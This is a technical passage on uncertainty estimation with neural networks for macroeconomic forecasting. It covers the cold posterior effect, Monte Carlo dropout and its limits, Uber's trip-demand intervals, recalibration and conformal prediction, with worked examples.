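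If the prior and the likelihood were right and the inference exact, no such adjustment should help. To test whether the variational approximation was the cause, Wenzel and colleagues replaced it with MCMC and raised the posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. The true posterior has T = 1, and a lower T gives a narrower, "cold" posterior. On an image task and a movie-review task, the network predicted much better with a cold posterior, and at T = 1 it did worse than a single network trained in the usual way. They concluded that something was wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the inference, and questioned the value of better approximations to a posterior that predicts poorly.

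Izmailov and colleagues reached a different conclusion a year later. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves, and computed every gradient on the full dataset using 512 specialised chips. On the same two tasks, the posterior at T = 1 beat ordinary training. On the movie reviews, it also had better accuracy and log-likelihood than every other temperature they tried. They traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images and is not correctly described by a standard likelihood. Macroeconomists do not usually augment their data, so this cause would rarely apply to them.

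The small regression tests by Izmailov and colleagues are closer to economic forecasting. They fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to five standard datasets and measured its errors over 20 random splits of the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usually beat the alternatives on both squared error and log-likelihood, often by a wide margin, and it needed only a single chain of 100 iterations, the first ten of them discarded. The argument that variational inference saves computation is thus much weaker for a network of the size that macroeconomic data can support. On test images heavily corrupted with noise or blur, however, the near-exact posterior did worse than even a single ordinary network. A better posterior may therefore not help a forecaster cope with a quarter like the spring of 2020.

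Work from 2025 and 2026 has shifted attention back to the approximation. The theorem of Odgers and colleagues gives a reason for cold posteriors that does not depend on a faulty prior, likelihood or augmentation. Treating the weights as independent overstates the predictive variance for inputs like the training data, and a lower temperature reduces it. In the linear case, fitting independent weights to a posterior at temperature T leaves the means unchanged and multiplies every fitted variance by T. Odgers and colleagues note that Harvey and colleagues (2025) had also found that the standard variational objective gives underconfident predictions.

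No single temperature corrects the variance for both inputs in the two-weight example. A temperature of 0.53 brings the fitted variance for (1,−1) down from 0.38 to the correct 0.2. It also lowers the variance for (1,1) to 0.2, but the exact value is 3.8, which would take a temperature of 10. Odgers and colleagues find the same conflict in general, with cold posteriors working better on familiar inputs and warm ones on unfamiliar inputs.

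Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the idea on three image datasets without augmentation. They trained networks with several approximate methods, four prior families and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Bayes by Backprop and a newer method that also assumes independent weights both showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. Other methods gave more varied results, which fits the view that the approximation plays a large part in the effect. The prior family made little difference, whereas Blundell and colleagues had found a large gap between priors on handwritten digits. Izmailov and colleagues had also found little difference, with three prior families reaching accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the movie reviews.

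Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first and then tune the temperature on validation data, before spending much effort on the prior. This is sound advice for datasets with thousands of images, but it is harder to follow with GDP. Németh and Hadházi set aside only eight quarters for validation. With a noise variance of 0.36 and a weight variance of 0.09, halving the temperature reduces the total standard deviation only from 0.67 to 0.64, and one cannot distinguish those two densities with eight outcomes.

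## Monte Carlo dropout: random switching-off of units as approximate inference

Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters and needs a modified training program. Monte Carlo dropout avoids both because it takes its randomness from dropout, a step that many networks already include. Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described dropout in 2014 as a way to reduce overfitting that takes little computation, and did not have predictive densities in mind. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training a network with dropout already amounts to approximate variational inference. If they are right, a forecaster can get a predictive density from an existing network trained with dropout, without retraining it.

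### Dropout in training

At each training step, dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability p, the dropout rate. For a network with one hidden layer, the masked forecast is

f = c + Σ v_j h_j d_j/(1 − p)

where h_j is the output of unit j, v_j is its weight in the output layer and c is a constant. The mask d_j equals one if the unit stays on and zero if it does not. Dividing by the keep probability, 1 − p, leaves the average forecast unchanged. Suppose ten units each contribute 0.1 and c is zero, so the full network forecasts 1. With p = 0.1, each active unit contributes 0.111. A mask that switches off two units gives a forecast of 0.89, and a mask that leaves all ten on gives 1.11.

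Training computes the error of the masked network, adjusts the weights and draws a new mask for the next observation. Averaged over all masks, the squared error is

(y − f̄)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ(v_j h_j)²

where f̄ is the forecast of the full network. The second term is the variance that the masks add, and it acts as a form of shrinkage. A single unit that contributes 1 on its own adds a penalty of 0.111, whereas ten units that contribute 0.1 each add only 0.011. Dropout therefore encourages the network to spread its forecast over many units. Programmers usually turn dropout off after training and forecast with the full network. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on.

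### Why dropout training resembles variational inference

Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting every weight that leads out of it to zero, so a random mask is a random draw of weights. A weight with learned value m equals m with probability 1 − p and zero with probability p, and all the weights leaving the same unit share one draw. This two-valued (Bernoulli) distribution is the q(w) that Gal and Ghahramani use to approximate the posterior. Training adjusts m but not p. In the earlier network with 130 inputs and 50 hidden units, masks on the hidden layer alone produce 2^50 networks, about 10^15, from the same 6,601 parameters.

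As before, the negative ELBO for this q is the expected squared error divided by 2s², plus the KL penalty. Dropout training already computes an unbiased estimate of the squared-error term by drawing one random mask per observation. For the penalty, Gal and Ghahramani assume a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1/l, where l is the "prior length-scale". Up to a constant, the negative log of this prior at w is l²w²/2. Its average under q is (1 − p)l²m²/2, because w² equals m² with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. The rest of the penalty depends on p but not on m, so it doesn't affect training when p is fixed.

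Now let τ = 1/s², the precision of the noise. (The earlier formula for the KL penalty used τ for the prior's standard deviation, which is 1/l here.) Dividing the negative ELBO by τN, where N is the number of observations, gives

(1/N) Σ ½(y_t − f_t)² + [(1 − p)l²/(2τN)] Σm²

The second term has the same form as weight decay, a standard penalty of λΣm² that keeps weights small. Dropout training with squared error and weight decay therefore approximately minimises the negative ELBO for any p, l and τ that satisfy

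τ = (1 − p)l²/(2Nλ)

Gal and Ghahramani write p for the probability of keeping a unit, so p replaces 1 − p in their version. They state the result for a deep Gaussian process, a distribution over functions closely related to very wide networks with random weights.

### The forecasting recipe and the noise it assumes

A forecaster with a trained network then takes four steps:

1. Feed in the new inputs and run the network T times, drawing new masks each time.
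2. Take the mean of the T outputs as the point forecast.
3. Compute the variance of the T outputs, which represents weight uncertainty.
4. Add 1/τ, the noise variance, to get the variance of the predictive density.

The full density is the average of T normal curves, one centred on each output and each with variance 1/τ. The log score is the log of this density at the observed outcome. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their charts and found that ten gave a reasonable picture. But ten passes are few for estimating a density, because a standard deviation estimated from ten normal draws has a standard error of about 24%, compared with about 2% for 1,000 draws.

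Suppose the keep probability is 0.9, l = 1, N = 200 and λ = 0.001. Then τ = 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and the noise standard deviation is 1/√2.25 = 0.67. Each row of the following table changes only one of these four values.

| Change | τ | Noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 400 observations instead of 200 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| λ = 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 22.5 | 0.21 |
| l = 0.1 instead of 1 | 0.0225 | 6.7 |
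| Loss uses the full squared error, without the ½ | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| Program divides by the keep probability in training | 2.78 | 0.60 |

The last two rows are differences in programming convention. They matter because most software omits the ½ and divides by the keep probability, but the formula assumes neither.

The formula for τ does not use the outcomes y, so the noise variance it implies for a given weight decay can be far from the actual noise in the series. In the table, doubling the sample without changing λ raises the assumed noise by 41%, although GDP growth has become no noisier. It is more useful to estimate τ from held-out data and then solve the formula for the weight decay that matches it.

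In their regression benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ with the best log-likelihood on validation data, set l to 0.01 for most datasets and derived λ from the formula. With 200 observations and τ = 2.25, that length-scale gives a λ of 10⁻⁷, which is almost no weight decay.

### The benchmarks of 2015 and 2016

The benchmarks covered ten standard regression datasets and mostly used a hidden layer of 50 units and 20 random splits into training and test data. They compared dropout with Graves's 2011 variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, which José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams published in 2015. Dropout had the best average log score on all ten datasets; the table shows four of them.

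| Dataset | Observations | Graves's method | Probabilistic backpropagation | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Year prediction | 515,345 | −3.62 | −3.60 | −3.59 |

On squared error, dropout was at least as good everywhere except on the yacht data.

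These scores depend heavily on the tuned noise variance. The dropout rates were only 0.05 and 0.005, and when Gal and Ghahramani set the rate to zero on the Boston data, the log score fell from −2.46 to −2.59. A single ordinary network with a well-chosen τ thus scored within 0.02 of probabilistic backpropagation and far better than Graves's method. The random masks improved the score by 0.13, which is useful but less than the comparison with Graves's method suggests.

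The published figures also understated what dropout could do, because training time was limited to match the rival method's. Training ten times longer raised the Boston score to −2.39 and the score on an energy-efficiency dataset from −1.99 to −1.72. Adding a second hidden layer raised the latter to −1.48. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) pointed out that some later papers had compared fully trained models with dropout results from the short runs, which made the newer methods look better than they were.

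However, random splits are an easy test for a forecasting model. They scatter the test observations among the training observations, so the test inputs are rarely unfamiliar. A forecast of next quarter's GDP can use only past data, and conditions may have changed since.

### Recurrent networks: one mask per sequence

Recurrent networks read a series one period at a time and carry a hidden state forward:

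h_t = g(Ax_t + Uh_{t−1} + b)

The matrices A and U are the same in every period. A follow-up paper by the same two researchers, *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows that the dropout mask must also stay fixed, because a draw from q(w) sets the weights for the whole sequence. The program draws one mask for the inputs and one for the hidden state, uses them in every period and draws new ones only for the next pass. Researchers had usually drawn a new mask in each period and applied no dropout to the recurrent connections, because new noise there at every step tended to destroy the network's memory.

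Whether the mask is redrawn each quarter or kept fixed has a large effect on the width of the density. Suppose a forecast adds up eight quarterly amounts, each the sum of ten equal contributions of 0.1, with p = 0.1. With a new mask in every quarter, the errors partly cancel and the total has a standard deviation of 0.30. With one mask for all eight quarters, it is 0.84. The larger figure fits the idea of weight uncertainty better, because a weight that is too high in one quarter is too high in all of them. The paper tested the method on language tasks, where it reduced overfitting, so its results are not evidence about the calibration of economic densities.

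### The spread of a single dropout layer

How wide is the spread that the masks produce? For one layer the answer is exact. The mask d_j has variance p(1 − p), so d_j/(1 − p) has variance p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, so the variances of the units' contributions add up:

Var[f] = p/(1 − p) · Σ(v_j h_j)²

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) contains the same derivation. With p = 0.1 and ten equal contributions that sum to 1, the variance is 0.111 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.011, and the standard deviation is 0.11. If the contributions sum to 8, each is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.84.

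If the target is inflation in percent, a forecast of 8% thus gets eight times the spread of a forecast of 1%, however many high-inflation quarters the sample contains. That may do little harm for inflation, which tends to be more volatile when it is high. The assumption is worse for GDP growth, because a forecast near zero can get a very narrow spread even though a recession may be on the way. The spread can still be wide if the units' contributions cancel. For example, five units at 0.8 and five at −0.8 give a forecast of zero with a standard deviation of 0.84. The constant c has no spread, so subtracting average growth from the target before training moves the point of least spread from zero growth to average growth.

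The predictive spread also depends on the nonlinear function g. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated beyond the data. With rectified linear units, the spread grew with distance from the data. With the hyperbolic tangent, it stayed bounded, and they had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. The one-layer formula suggests that this is because the outputs of rectified linear units can keep growing with the inputs, which makes Σ(v_j h_j)² grow too, while those of the hyperbolic tangent stay between −1 and 1. A band that widens in extrapolation may therefore reflect only the size of the activations.

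The formula does not include the number of observations. As the sample grows, the weights converge, so the contributions and their spread converge too. In the one-predictor regression from the previous section, with a noise variance of 0.42, the posterior standard deviation of the weight falls from 0.046 with 200 quarters to 0.023 with 800, while the dropout standard deviation is 0.11 in both cases. The dropout standard deviation does fall as the number of units grows. Spreading the forecast of 1 over 50 equal contributions instead of ten cuts it to 0.05, although the extra units add no information about the economy.

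### A spread that ignores the data

Ian Osband made this objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, using a linear network with one layer that forecasts a constant. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected his solution for the weights and tested the result. With K units and a target whose average is ȳ, training with dropout converges to a variance of

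Kp(1 − p)ȳ²/(K(1 − p) + p)²

which depends on the dropout rate, the number of units and the size of the target. It does not depend on the number of observations or on the noise in them.

For the test, they trained networks of 500 units on 3,200 draws from a normal distribution with mean 10. The standard deviation was 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. They then ran each network a million times with dropout on. The last column of the table gives the variance of an ordinary estimate of the mean, which is the noise variance divided by 3,200.

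| Dropout rate | Noise standard deviation | Variance by formula | Measured variance | Variance of an estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

A hundredfold increase in the noise variance should raise weight uncertainty a hundredfold, but it raised the dropout variance by less than a third. Increasing the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled that variance.

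Verdoja and Kyrki got similar results from a nonlinear network trained on 32,000 samples. On a noisy target with a constant mean, the spread was constant and proportional to the dropout rate, provided the output layer had no constant term. With a constant term, training set that term to the mean and the other weights to zero, so the spread was zero. They suggest limiting dropout to the inner layers if the target varies widely.

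Part of this criticism is mistaken. The spread of the passes represents weight uncertainty, and 1/τ represents the noise, so the spread should not match the noise in the data. But the spread should still rise with the noise and fall with the sample size, and it does neither when the dropout rate is fixed.

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a general result for any network and loss: duplicating every observation in a dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average, which duplication does not affect. They call the result "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that the weight penalty stays fixed. A forecaster who follows the formula for τ, with l and τ held constant, would halve the weight decay λ when N doubles. That would not solve the problem, since weaker weight decay allows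 larger weights and the spread could even grow.

### Whether it is variational inference at all

A different objection is that the derivation relies on a KL divergence between q and the prior that is undefined, as Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. The divergence is defined only if q gives zero probability to every outcome that has zero probability under the prior. A normal prior gives zero probability to any single value, such as exactly zero, whereas dropout puts all of its probability on such values. Bayes by Backprop would have the same problem if the standard deviation of a weight reached exactly zero.

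Gal and Ghahramani had dealt with this by replacing each of the two values with a very narrow normal distribution, and Gal's doctoral thesis proposed a fine grid of possible values instead. Hron and colleagues proved that, after subtracting a constant that tends to infinity, both approaches lead to the same objective, the average of log q(w) − log p(w) under q, which they named the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradient with respect to m is the one that dropout training already uses, so the objection does not require a change to the training procedure.

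Without the infinite constant, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence in general, so a higher value need not mean a better model. With Bayes by Backprop, a forecaster can try to choose the prior and s² by maximising the ELBO. Under dropout, the same search could favour whichever settings suit the two-valued q. Hron and colleagues suggest this is one reason researchers usually have to choose the prior's settings by validation error.

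Le Folgoc and colleagues compared variational fits on a ten-weight regression, which also shows the limits of the two-valued q. They gave dropout the true noise standard deviation of 0.25 because it has no built-in way to estimate the noise. With each weight either on or off, dropout could represent only 2^10 = 1,024 functions. None was the true one, so dropout assigned the true model zero probability, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. The fits with normal weights all had finite divergences.

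The zero probability matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, because any finite set of weights almost surely misses the exact truth, and adding normal noise with variance 1/τ smooths the 1,024 functions into a continuous density. The location of those functions is a more serious problem. They all come from setting some elements of a single weight vector to zero, so the gaps between them depend on the size of the weights rather than on how well the data determine those weights. The exact posterior in this regression has one peak, but dropout produces many separate ones.

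Le Folgoc and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which dropout changes the prior. Each weight gets an on-off switch, and the programmer sets its prior probability of being on. Training finds the single best value for each weight, and forecasting draws the switches from their prior. A full Bayesian treatment would instead use the data to learn which switches are probably off.

### Gaps in the data

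A December 2025 comparison tested whether dropout's band widens where data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, generated data from a wavy curve with a random quadratic trend:

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

where the r's are standard normal draws. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, but the training data left out the stretch from −0.5 to 0.5. They fitted 15, 50 and 150 points with low noise and also tried a higher noise level with 50. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 rectified linear units and a dropout rate of 0.15. Its rivals were a Gaussian process, which gives exact Bayesian forecasts for an assumed degree of smoothness, and a small Bayesian network fitted by MCMC.

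Both competing methods gave narrow bands near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the edges. The dropout band had about the same width everywhere. A test with two inputs and a hole in the middle of the data gave the same pattern. In that test, the Gaussian process needed 500 points and the dropout network needed 10,000 to fit the sampled region equally well. The dropout variance stayed flat across the hole, although the network's errors there were large.

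Djupskås and colleagues also found that the mean curve varied with the network's random starting weights. Across 100 starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156, but the spread was flat in all four of the starts they plotted. Pooling the forecasts of several starts gave a band much more like the Bayesian ones, because the forecasts were similar near the data and differed in the gap.

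This narrow test uses small networks, artificial curves and a single dropout rate fixed after an initial search. It reports neither coverage nor log scores, and according to the paper, rejecting the method would take further experiments. The result is still consistent with the limit that Foong and colleagues proved for networks with one hidden layer, and with the one-layer formula, in which activations in a gap are usually similar in size to those on either side. The widening in the carbon dioxide experiment does not contradict this result, because there the inputs moved far outside their previous range.

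### Tuning, learned rates and cost

Defenders of dropout reply that a forecaster can try several values of the rate p and of τ, and keep the pair with the best log score on held-out data. In the one-predictor regression, with ten equal contributions summing to 1, a rate of about 2% reproduces the exact weight standard deviation of 0.046 for 200 quarters. For 800 quarters, the matching rate is about 0.5%. Re-tuning can therefore make the spread shrink as data accumulate. It may also explain why rates as low as 0.05 and 0.005 suited benchmarks with small networks.

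Tuning the dropout rate p changes the width of the predictive band but hardly changes its shape. With a single dropout layer, lowering p reduces the spread by roughly the same proportion for every input, so it cannot make the band wider in a gap in the training data than at the training points. Tuning p on quarterly data is also difficult, as is tuning a posterior's temperature, because a few dozen held-out quarters provide little evidence for choosing one value over another.

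The effect of p on the results is less clear than the one-layer formula implies. In the carbon dioxide experiment, the hyperbolic tangent networks trained with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 began with different spreads, but these were almost indistinguishable by the end of training. Had the contributions been fixed, the higher rate would have given a 50% wider spread. This evidence comes from one series and very large networks, whereas Verdoja and Kyrki found that the rate was crucial in small ones. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes much of dropout's weaker calibration compared with ensembles (sets of separately trained networks) to its dependence on the rate.

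Other researchers let training choose the rate. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* replaces the on-off mask with multiplication by a normal variable that has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), and maximises the ELBO over that variance. Training can set a separate rate for each layer, unit or weight. On images of handwritten digits and small photographs, learned rates gave classification errors equal to or below those of fixed rates, and smaller networks learned much lower rates. These experiments measured accuracy, and the theory behind the method is shaky. It needs a prior proportional to 1/|w|, whose total probability is infinite. Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior generally has the same defect, so there is no valid distribution for q to approximate. They suggest that the method works instead as a form of penalised fitting.

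*Concrete Dropout*, published in 2017, keeps the Bernoulli interpretation but changes the mask so that gradient descent can adjust the dropout rate p along with the weights. It reports better-calibrated uncertainty in large models without a computationally demanding search over rates. The method partly addresses the objection about duplicated data, since p can now fall as the sample grows. Osband and colleagues accept that it improves the approximation given enough data, but note that it comes with no guarantee of how quickly or closely the approximation approaches the exact posterior.

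The remaining argument for dropout is that it takes little computation. The passes can run in parallel, so a thousand of them need not take longer than one. On a ship-engine dataset in the 2015 benchmark, dropout took 95 seconds to train the final network and 276 seconds per split including the search for τ, compared with 220 seconds for probabilistic backpropagation. Low computing time matters much more to a company with millions of observations than to a central bank with 300. For networks of 50 units, near-exact MCMC is also feasible, as is training ten dropout networks from different starting weights, the kind of remedy Djupskås and colleagues suggest.

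### Calibration when the data shift

Forecasters need reliable estimates of uncertainty most when conditions change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty when the data change. They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertising data, then tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, including images rotated, blurred or corrupted with increasing severity. The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles and ordinary networks with temperature scaling, which rescales a classifier's probabilities to match held-out data.

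Every method's calibration worsened as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not reliably carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling did well on familiar inputs but fell behind as the shift became severe. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks were often enough. Variational inference looked promising on small image datasets but was difficult to train on larger ones. Under shift, dropout generally did better than an ordinary network and worse than an ensemble.

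These were classification tasks with thousands of examples or more, so the ranking may not hold for a quarterly series with 300 observations. The finding about temperature scaling transfers more easily. Like temperature scaling, tuning p and τ on the quarters before 2020 fits the width of the density to familiar conditions, and it would not have widened the density enough for the spring of 2020.

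## Trip demand at Uber: adding the noise back and recalibrating the intervals

Low computing time makes Monte Carlo dropout attractive to companies that forecast many series at once. Uber forecasts trip numbers to prepare for special events and set driver incentives, and it monitors millions of internal metrics for faults. One of its earlier neural networks gave only point forecasts, which led to many false alarms on holidays. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, built a network that also gives intervals, and measured the coverage of those intervals after adding each source of variance.

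### The data and the two networks

The data are daily counts of completed trips in eight large cities in the United States and Canada over four years. Zhu and Laptev trained on the first three years, used the next four months for validation and tested on the last eight months. Each training example pairs 28 days of trips with the next day's count as the target. Sliding this window forward a day at a time gives roughly 8,500 overlapping examples, compared with about 300 quarters of US GDP. Zhu and Laptev took logs of the counts and subtracted the first day's log from the rest of each window, so the network forecasts growth since the start of the window.

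The forecasting system uses long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the hidden state carries over from one period to the next. Zhu and Laptev first trained an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder, with two layers of 128 and 32 units, compresses the 28 days into a fixed-size vector called an embedding, from which the decoder predicts the next few days. They then discarded the decoder and fed the embedding and external features such as holidays into a prediction network with three layers of 128, 64 and 16 units. They used the same weights for all eight cities.

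They measured accuracy by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which expresses each miss as a percentage of the average of forecast and outcome.

| Model | Average error over eight cities (%) | Lowest city | Highest city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's trips | 13.5 | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Yesterday's trips with a holiday adjustment from a random forest | 12.5 | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| Plain LSTM | 9.2 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
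| Encoder and prediction network | 5.9 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

The first baseline is weak because it uses the previous day's trips, while demand follows a weekly cycle. When Zhu and Laptev plotted the embeddings, weekdays and weekends formed separate clusters, with Fridays mostly in between. Trips on the same day of the previous week would have been a harder baseline to beat. The improvement from 9.2% to 5.9% is hard to attribute to either the encoder or the holiday features, because the plain LSTM lacks both.

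### Three sources of variance

The 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96η, where η² combines three sources of variance. One is weight uncertainty, which Zhu and Laptev measure by the spread of forecasts with dropout on in the prediction network. Another is what they call misspecification, the risk that a new series looks unlike anything in the training data. To capture it, they also apply dropout in the encoder, so that the embedding varies from pass to pass. The last is the noise, which they estimate from errors on the validation data. The algorithm has five steps:

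1. Run the encoder on the 28-day window with dropout on, using one mask for the whole sequence.
2. Add the external features to the embedding and run the prediction network, also with dropout on.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a few hundred times. The mean of the outputs is the forecast and their variance is η₁².
4. Run both networks on the validation set with dropout off and average the squared errors to get η₂².
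5. Compute η = √(η₁² + η₂²) and report the forecast plus or minus 1.96η.

Reversing the log transformation turns this into a percentage band. If η is 0.08, a forecast of 10,000 trips gets an interval from about 8,550 to 11,700.

With a dropout rate of 5% in every layer, coverage on the test data rose as follows.

| Variance included | Average coverage of 95% intervals | Chicago | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
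| Dropout in the prediction network | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in both networks | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Dropout in both networks, plus noise | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

The reported percentages are consistent with 263 test days per city, which gives the coverage of a correct 95% interval a standard error of about 1.3 points if misses are independent. Six of the eight cities are within two standard errors of 95%. Chicago is more than three below and Boston more than three above, and these deviations offset each other in the average, which makes the intervals look better calibrated than they are in those two cities. Boston's interval reached 95.8% before Zhu and Laptev added any noise, although its forecasts had the largest average error of the eight cities, so the spread of its dropout forecasts must have been very wide.

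If the errors were normal and the intervals equally wide every day, the average coverage rates would imply that dropout in the prediction network contributes about 39% of η², dropout in the encoder 33% and the noise 28%. In the worked example in the first section, noise made up 80% of the variance, and a band without it covered only 63% of outcomes. Omitting the noise reduced coverage less at Uber because the dropout spread was large relative to the noise.

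It is less clear that dropout in the encoder measures misspecification. It adds variance to every forecast, including those from ordinary windows, so higher coverage does not show that the extra width appears where the data are unusual. The best evidence that it does is New Year's Eve, which had a much larger predicted standard deviation than the other holidays in the test data and which Uber also found the hardest day to forecast. Since the noise term is constant, the difference must come from dropout. But the spread of a dropout layer's output grows with the size of the units' contributions, so a forecast of an exceptional jump in trips could get a wide interval for that reason alone.

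Zhu and Laptev also used the intervals to detect anomalies, raising an alarm whenever a metric fell outside its 95% interval. On 100 metrics labelled by hand, the system caught all 17 anomalies and raised four false alarms, a precision of 80.95%. Four false alarms among the 83 normal metrics is a rate of about 5%, as one would expect from a calibrated 95% interval. Each forecast took less than ten milliseconds. Across all of Uber's metrics, precision improved by 4% over the previous ad hoc method.

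### What the held-out noise estimate assumes

Zhu and Laptev did not use Gal and Ghahramani's formula for the noise variance, because a forecaster rarely knows the right prior in advance and the intervals can vary drastically with it. Their alternative is the average squared error over V held-out observations:

ŝ² = (1/V) Σ(y_v − f(x_v,ŵ))²

If the network's forecasts are right on average, the expected value of this estimate is s² plus the variance of the forecast due to the limited training sample. The estimate therefore overstates the noise, as Zhu and Laptev acknowledge. Because it already includes weight uncertainty, adding η₁² counts that uncertainty twice. With a noise variance of 0.36 and a weight variance of 0.09, the held-out estimate would be 0.45 and the total 0.54, so a nominal 95% interval would cover about 97% of outcomes.

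That error is small and fairly harmless, but it makes the average coverage of 95.2% harder to explain. On the rough split above, the held-out errors had only about half the standard deviation of the test errors. The test period was further from the training data and included several holidays. Zhu and Laptev had also chosen the dropout rate by its performance on the validation set, which makes errors there look smaller. The intervals may therefore have had good average coverage because the dropout spread made up for a noise estimate that was too low. A band built from the held-out errors alone would have tested this, but they did not report one.

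The estimate assumes that the noise has the same variance for every input and date, and that the held-out period resembles the future. These assumptions are tolerable for trip counts because taking logs lets the interval grow with demand and a company with daily data can update the estimate often.

A recession violates both assumptions. Suppose a forecaster uses a few calm years to estimate that the noise in quarterly GDP growth has a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points. If that standard deviation doubles in a recession, the 95% interval covers only 67% of outcomes. In the second quarter of 2020, GDP fell by about 8%, more than twelve times the estimated standard deviation. Dropout would not have widened the interval enough, because the spread of its predictions hardly responds to a rise in the noise.

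Including the recession in the held-out data instead makes later intervals too wide. If seven of eight held-out errors are 0.65 points and one is 8 points, the estimated standard deviation is 2.9 points, and every later interval in calm times is more than four times too wide. If errors are independent, a variance estimated from eight quarters has a standard error of 50% even without such an outlier, compared with about 5% for one estimated from Uber's roughly 960 held-out city-days.

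Besher and colleagues also note that intervals based only on the standard deviation of past errors can be severely miscalibrated when the variance changes over time, especially for forecasts several steps ahead.

### Correcting probabilities after training

Another approach, ex-post calibration, leaves the trained model unchanged and learns a correction that brings its predicted probabilities into line with observed frequencies. Temperature scaling is one example. Borgohain and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian network, which is supposed to give good probabilities without any correction. Their task was to predict whether an observation belongs to a given class, as an economist does when forecasting whether a recession will begin within a year.

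They trained an ordinary network and a variational Bayesian network, each with two hidden layers of four units, on 20 public datasets of 194 to 35,000 rows, keeping 20% of each for testing. They then corrected the ordinary network's scores in three ways. Logistic calibration fits an S-shaped curve from the score to a probability, beta calibration fits a more flexible curve, and isotonic calibration fits a rising step function. The corrected networks had an advantage because they used about 20% more data than the Bayesian network.

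The Bayesian network still had the best average rank of the five methods on log loss, the negative of the log score. It averaged 2.1, compared with 2.7 for beta calibration, 2.8 for the uncorrected network, 3.2 for logistic calibration and 4.3 for isotonic calibration. In pairwise tests, only the Bayesian network's lead over isotonic calibration was clear.

Part of the Bayesian network's lead comes from datasets where the ordinary network apparently learned nothing from its inputs, which recalibration cannot fix. On a dataset of image segments with seven equally common classes, the ordinary network scored 0.410 with or without a correction, exactly the score of a constant forecast of one in seven. The Bayesian network scored 0.012. Two other datasets show the same pattern. Without these three datasets, the average ranks in the published results are 2.3 for the Bayesian network and 2.4 for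 beta calibration, which is practically a tie.

Recalibration can also make predictions worse when held-out data are scarce. On the smallest dataset, with 194 patients, isotonic calibration raised the log loss from 0.58 to 1.78. On a dataset of 946 vehicles, all three corrections raised the log loss to roughly three times its original value or more. A forecaster with a few dozen quarters of data should therefore prefer a correction with one or two parameters to a flexible curve.

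### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction builds an interval from the sizes of past errors, without assuming that they are normally distributed. The usual version, split conformal prediction, holds out V observations from training and ranks their absolute errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, it takes the error whose rank is 0.9 × (V + 1), rounded up, and sets the interval's limits that distance above and below each new forecast.

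Suppose a forecaster of GDP growth has 19 held-out errors. Sorted by size, in percentage points, they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.4. The required rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th error is 1.5. A forecast of 2% growth therefore gets an interval from 0.5% to 3.5%.

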